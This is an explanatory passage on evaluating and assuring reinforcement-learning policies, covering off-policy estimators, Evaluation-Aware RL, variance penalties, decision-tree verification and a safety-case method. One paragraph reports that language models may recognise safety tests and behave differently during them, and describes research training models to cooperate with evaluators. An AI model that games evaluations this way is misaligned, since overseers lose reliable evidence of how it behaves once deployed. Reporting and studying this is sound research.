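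The estimator also tolerates some error in both of its parts. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) proves that the bias depends on the product of the two errors. If the learned value is 7 instead of 9 and the weights are 10% too low, the average estimate is $7 + 0.9 \times 2 = 8.8$, which is only 0.2 too low.

No estimator is best in every setting. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, noted that earlier papers had tested their methods under such different conditions that choosing between the methods was hard. The medical study *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four estimates side by side for this reason. It also had to estimate the behaviour policy from the records, which adds another source of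 error to the weights.

### A driving test for policies

Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, change the policy instead of the estimator. Their method, EvA-RL, trains a policy to earn a high return and to be easy to evaluate:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\left(V^{\pi}(s) - \hat{V}(s)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $s$ is a starting state, $V^\pi(s)$ is the policy's true expected return from $s$, and $\hat{V}(s)$ is the evaluator's estimate of that return. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much accuracy matters. A policy has high evaluability if the expected squared error is small, so the same policy may have high evaluability with one evaluator and low evaluability with another.

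The policy changes constantly during training, so the evaluator has to work quickly and with little data. Deshmukh and colleagues compare their solution to a driving test, which judges general ability from a few situations. They run the policy from a small set of starting states in an "assessment environment", which can be a simulator, a simplified version of the task, or the task itself with starting states chosen by an expert.

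In an early version of the experiments, the assessment had five starting states, drawn at random from the episodes of an ordinary agent. Each run lasted 10 steps in simple arcade games and 25 steps in simulated robot tasks, compared with 200 and 1,000 steps for ordinary episodes. The evaluator is a transformer that receives the five starting states, the five returns and one more state, and predicts the policy's return from that state. Training runs as follows:

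1. Train the policy for a while without the accuracy penalty. Record its returns in the assessment and in the full task.
2. Train the evaluator to predict the full returns of recent policies from their assessment results.
3. Update the policy to raise its return and reduce the evaluator's error.
4. Run the new policy in both environments, add the results to the records, and go back to step 2.

Step 3 also changes how the policy behaves during the assessment, because the evaluator's estimate depends on the assessment returns. If a policy did well in the assessment but badly in the full task, the evaluator would overestimate it and the penalty would rise, so training discourages such policies.

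A related problem is that language models may recognise a safety test and behave differently during it. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* describes training models to help evaluators predict the models' behaviour in deployment. One version, which trained models on synthetic documents about cooperating with evaluators, closed 70–100% of the gap between tested and deployed behaviour in several experiments.

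### What a fixed evaluator costs

If the evaluator never changes, a higher $\beta$ can't increase the policy's return. The proof takes only a few lines. Write $f(\pi)$ for the return and $g(\pi)$ for the squared error. Let $\pi_1$ be the best policy at $\beta_1$ and $\pi_2$ the best at a higher value $\beta_2$. Each is at least as good as the other at its own setting:

$$f(\pi_1) - \beta_1 g(\pi_1) \ge f(\pi_2) - \beta_1 g(\pi_2)$$

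$$f(\pi_2) - \beta_2 g(\pi_2) \ge f(\pi_1) - \beta_2 g(\pi_1)$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\beta_2 - \beta_1)\,(g(\pi_1) - g(\pi_2)) \ge 0$, so $\pi_2$'s error is no larger than $\pi_1$'s. The first inequality then gives $f(\pi_1) - f(\pi_2) \ge \beta_1 (g(\pi_1) - g(\pi_2)) \ge 0$, so $\pi_2$'s return is no higher than $\pi_1$'s. The same argument applies to any penalty with a fixed weight, including a penalty on cost.

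Suppose an evaluator always predicts a return of 8 for the building-site robot. If the robot takes the short route with probability $q$, its expected return is $8 + q$ and the squared error is $q^2$. For $\beta$ above 0.5, the best choice is $q = 1/(2\beta)$:

| $\beta$ | Share of trips on the short route | Expected return | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 100% | 9.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 8.5 | 0.25 |
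| 5 | 10% | 8.1 | 0.01 |

The robot sacrifices some return to make an otherwise wrong prediction accurate. If the evaluator were accurate for every policy, the error would always be zero and the penalty would not reduce the return.

Deshmukh and colleagues observed the trade-off in arcade games. They trained an evaluator on all the policies from an ordinary training run, froze it, and trained new policies from scratch. As $\beta$ rose, both error and return fell. When they let the evaluator keep learning slowly alongside the policy, return improved and the error stayed low. On the building site, a learning evaluator could change its prediction from 8 to 9, and the robot could keep taking the short route. No one has proved that training the two together always avoids the loss of return.

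### How accurate the predictions were

Deshmukh and colleagues compared EvA-RL with ordinary training followed by off-policy evaluation. The table shows results on three simulated robot tasks from the early version of the paper, which used five random seeds. Each entry gives the average absolute error in the estimated value of a state, with its standard error.

| Training and evaluation | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Ant |
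|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fitted Q-evaluation | 29.5 ± 9.5 | 57.3 ± 6.2 | 49.6 ± 9.8 |
| Ordinary, per-decision importance sampling | 3.3 ± 1.6 | 51.3 ± 37.4 | 25.9 ± 8.1 |
| Ordinary, doubly robust | 6.2 ± 2.2 | 32.3 ± 6.0 | 10.7 ± 4.5 |
| EvA-RL with its own evaluator | 3.5 ± 0.9 | 13.0 ± 0.7 | 2.9 ± 0.6 |

EvA-RL had by far the lowest error on Reacher and Ant and roughly tied with importance sampling on HalfCheetah. Its returns were close to those of ordinary training.

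The latest version of the paper uses 20 seeds and tunes the learned models used in fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust estimator, which makes the comparison fairer. It reports that EvA-RL consistently lowers evaluation error while keeping returns competitive.

Accurate values for individual states also give an accurate overall average. If the root-mean-square error over starting states is 3, the estimated average return is within 3 points of the true average. Using this bound requires knowing the error, which Deshmukh and colleagues measured by running the finished policies many times. An owner who can't do that has to assume that the evaluator is as accurate for the final policy as it was for the policies in its training records.

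It is also unclear how often the method would reduce testing. EvA-RL trains on returns from the full task, and the experiments used 10 million steps per agent. Running a finished Ant policy for another 100 episodes of 1,000 steps would add 1% to that total. This would measure the average return directly, although reliable values for many separate states would take more episodes. The comparison with off-policy estimators does not include this alternative. A short assessment would be more useful if engineers had to check many later policies on a real machine, provided that an evaluator trained in a simulator stayed accurate on that machine.

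Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that randomly chosen assessment states may not be the most informative. Their evaluator also receives only the return of each assessment run, so it cannot distinguish two policies with the same five returns, even if the agent nearly fell while following one of them.

### The variance hidden in the penalty

The objective compares the evaluator's estimate with the policy's *expected* return. Nobody knows that expectation during training, so the update uses the return $G$ of a single episode instead. This changes what the penalty measures:

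$$\mathbb{E}\left[(G - \hat{V})^2\right] = (V^\pi - \hat{V})^2 + \mathrm{Var}(G)$$

The first term is the evaluator's error. The second is the variance of the policy's own returns, which remains even if the evaluator is perfect.

On the building site, the short route's returns are 10 and −90, with variance $0.99 \times 0.01 \times 100^2 = 99$. The long route's variance is zero. With a perfect evaluator, the short route would score 9 and the long route 8 under the intended objective, for any $\beta$. Under the single-return version, they score $9 - 99\beta$ and 8, so the long route scores higher once $\beta$ exceeds $1/99$, or about 0.010.

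The experiments used coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1 in the arcade games and 0.0005 in the robot tasks. On the building site, the short route would still score higher at 0.01, by 8.01 to 8, but would score −0.9 at 0.1. The rewards in the games and robot tasks are on different scales from those on the building site, so the same coefficients may have had a larger or smaller effect there. Multiplying every reward on the building site by ten, for example, would lower the threshold from 0.010 to 0.0010.

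An owner may welcome this caution, since it keeps the robot off the route where it falls. Low variance also makes ordinary testing easier. It takes about 1,500 trips to estimate the short route's average return to within half a point with 95% confidence, but only one trip for a route that always earns 8. However, variance is a crude measure of danger. A route that earned 8 on 99% of trips and 108 on the rest would also have an average of 9 and a variance of 99. It would incur the same penalty, so the robot would avoid it too, even though it never earns less than the long route.

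Engineers who want only the intended penalty can reduce or remove the extra variance term. Averaging $n$ returns from the same starting state divides the variance by $n$, so ten returns would raise the robot's threshold to about 0.10. Using two independent episodes from that state can remove the term completely, because the average of $(G_1 - \hat{V})(G_2 - \hat{V})$ is $(V^\pi - \hat{V})^2$. Both methods need a simulator that can restart from the same state.

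Other researchers penalise spread on purpose. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, propose ranking policies by

$$P - \alpha\sigma$$

where $P$ is the average return, $\sigma$ is a measure of spread, and the user chooses $\alpha$.

They also trained policies with a version of evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to a network's parameters. Their version rewards a high average return over 32 episodes and penalises the standard deviation. It produced a smaller spread of returns than the ordinary version in all ten combinations of two simulated robots and five sources of randomness. On HalfCheetah with noisy observations, the spread fell from 193 to 127. A small spread doesn't show that a policy is good, since a robot that stands still also gets consistent returns.

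The measure of spread has to be chosen carefully because some measures miss rare failures. Flageat and colleagues mainly use the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a return from the median, because a few unusual episodes barely affect it. For the short route, the median return is 10 and 99% of returns equal it, so this measure is zero despite the falls. Standard deviation would detect the falls, but only if they happened during the test, and the robot has a 72% chance of not falling in 32 trips.

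### Policies that people and programs can check

Some policies are simple enough to analyse without running them. The water tank, for example, must never overflow or run dry. Suppose its controller opens the valve whenever the tank holds less than 50 litres and closes it otherwise, but may have to leave the valve in either position for three seconds. An open valve raises the level by at most 2 litres a second, so the level stays below 56 litres. A closed valve lets the level fall by at most 1 litre a second, so it stays at 47 litres or above. If the tank starts at 50 litres, it will therefore never overflow or run dry as long as these flow limits hold. A neural network might control the tank just as well, but it would be harder to check.

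VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, looks for such policies by copying a trained network into a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. The method has four steps:

1. Train a neural-network policy in the usual way.
2. Let the current tree act, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree visits.
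3. Train a new tree to copy those choices, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would lose the most value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the tree that performs best.

Recording the states that the tree itself visits matters because a tree trained only on the network's episodes would have no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. The researchers proved that their tree never loses a toy version of Pong and that another tree, which balances a pole on a cart, is stable. Each tree performed as well as the network it copied.

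These were small tasks in which the policy received a few meaningful numbers, such as the ball's position. A tree that worked from camera pixels could need so many questions that nobody could read it. As with safety filters, the proofs hold only for the model of the game or the cart.

Other researchers verify the network itself and accept that it will fail on some inputs. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses verification to divide a network's possible inputs into safe and potentially unsafe regions, so a shield needs to run only in the latter.

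### Building a safety argument

Even a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted an existing method for building such arguments to reinforcement learning. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages:

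1. Describe the system and where it will operate, and decide which safety requirements apply to the learned component.
2. Translate these into requirements that engineers can train and test for.
3. Plan the training data, often by choosing a simulator, and write separate plans for training, internal testing and verification.
4. Train the policy and test it internally.
5. Have an independent team verify it, using a plan that the developers have not seen.
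6. Test it as part of the complete system, and keep a log of its errors.

If any stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. The method doesn't require a particular learning algorithm, so the policy could be robust, constrained or filtered.

Imrie and colleagues used a simulated delivery vehicle in Safety-Gymnasium as an example. The vehicle had to reach its goal before running out of energy, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The verification team started some trials from random positions and others 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also ran a model checker, a program that computes the probability of each outcome from a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour.

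| Requirement | Developers: 1,000 random trials | Verifiers: 500 random trials | Verifiers: 250 trials near the obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average | 17.5 on average |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

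The vehicle passed every general test but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advised returning to stage 3. Without these targeted trials, the vehicle would have moved on to the final stage.

The time in unsafe zones is the clearer failure, because a vehicle with a true success rate of exactly 60% would score 57.6% or lower in about a quarter of such tests. The general tests also don't prove that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement, since a result of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate as low as about 58%.

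The second requirement also changed when the teams tested it. It limits the time in unsafe zones to 20 steps, but the teams compared that limit with an average over all missions. An average of 15.5 steps could include many missions well above 20, and an average cost budget has the same weakness.

Formal methods have a similar problem. Imrie and colleagues use code 2 for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal, but their formulas swap the two. As printed, the formulas require a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a misprint, since the reported results have the right labels, but a model checker would check the wrong formula in the same way as the right one. The model's probabilities also came from 5,000 trials of the same vehicle, so its results have sampling error and aren't a proof about the vehicle itself.

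### What each kind of evidence leaves out

The methods in the table below train or restrict policies in different ways, and each produces its own kind of evidence.

| Method | What it optimises | What it reports | What stays unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Return under the worst disturbance in a threat model | Return under the tested attacks, sometimes with a certified lower bound | Stronger attacks, disturbances outside the threat model, and harm that doesn't lower the return |
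| Constrained | Return within a limit on expected cost | Average return and average cost | Rare, very costly episodes, harm that the cost signal omits, and cost in a changed environment |
| Filtered | Return, using only actions that the filter allows | Violations and corrections, sometimes with a proof that holds for a model | Errors in the filter's model or sensors, and the policy's safety without the filter |
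| Verified | Return, often by copying a network into a simpler policy | A proof that the policy has a stated property in a model | Differences between the model and the world, and properties that nobody stated |
| Evaluation-aware | Return minus a penalty for errors in predicting it | A predicted return and the average size of the error | Harm, rare failures that the evaluator has not learned about, and behaviour under attack |

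Deshmukh and colleagues don't discuss adversarial training or cost constraints in their paper, and no published experiment appears to compare evaluation-aware training with either. Any comparison therefore has to rest on what the methods measure. An error of 3 points in a predicted return can't be ranked against a drop of 3 points under attack, because the first measures how accurately the return was predicted and the second measures how much the attack lowered it.

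A policy can be predictable and still do harm. If a robot earned 12 points on every trip by driving over a power cable, and the reward did not depend on the cable, an evaluator could predict the robot's return perfectly. EvA-RL would therefore not discourage this behavior. A cost budget would, but only if someone had defined damage to the cable as a cost.

Predictable returns in training are also weak evidence of how a policy will perform against a new opponent. For example, a player who always picks rock against an opponent who always picks scissors has a perfectly predictable return until the opponent switches to paper. KataGo's network learns to estimate its chance of winning while it learns to play, much as EvA-RL trains its evaluator alongside the policy, but KataGo's estimates gave almost no warning of the ring attack.

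Conversely, a robust policy can be hard to assess. Suppose a certificate guarantees a policy a return of at least 500, and its actual return ranges from 500 to 6,000 depending on the weather and the load. The owner would still need many trials to estimate the average. Memory also makes off-policy evaluation harder. Agents that remember earlier observations resist false readings better, but their choices depend on everything they have observed, and old records may contain few histories like the ones the new policy will produce.

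Some of these methods could be combined. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that an assessment could measure risk as well as returns, so an evaluator might learn to predict cost. The evaluator would have difficulty predicting rare harm. A robot that falls on 1% of trips along the short route has only a 4.9% chance of falling during five assessment trips. The evaluator would have to learn about the danger from the records of earlier policies, or an expert would have to start the robot in the places where it is most likely to fall.
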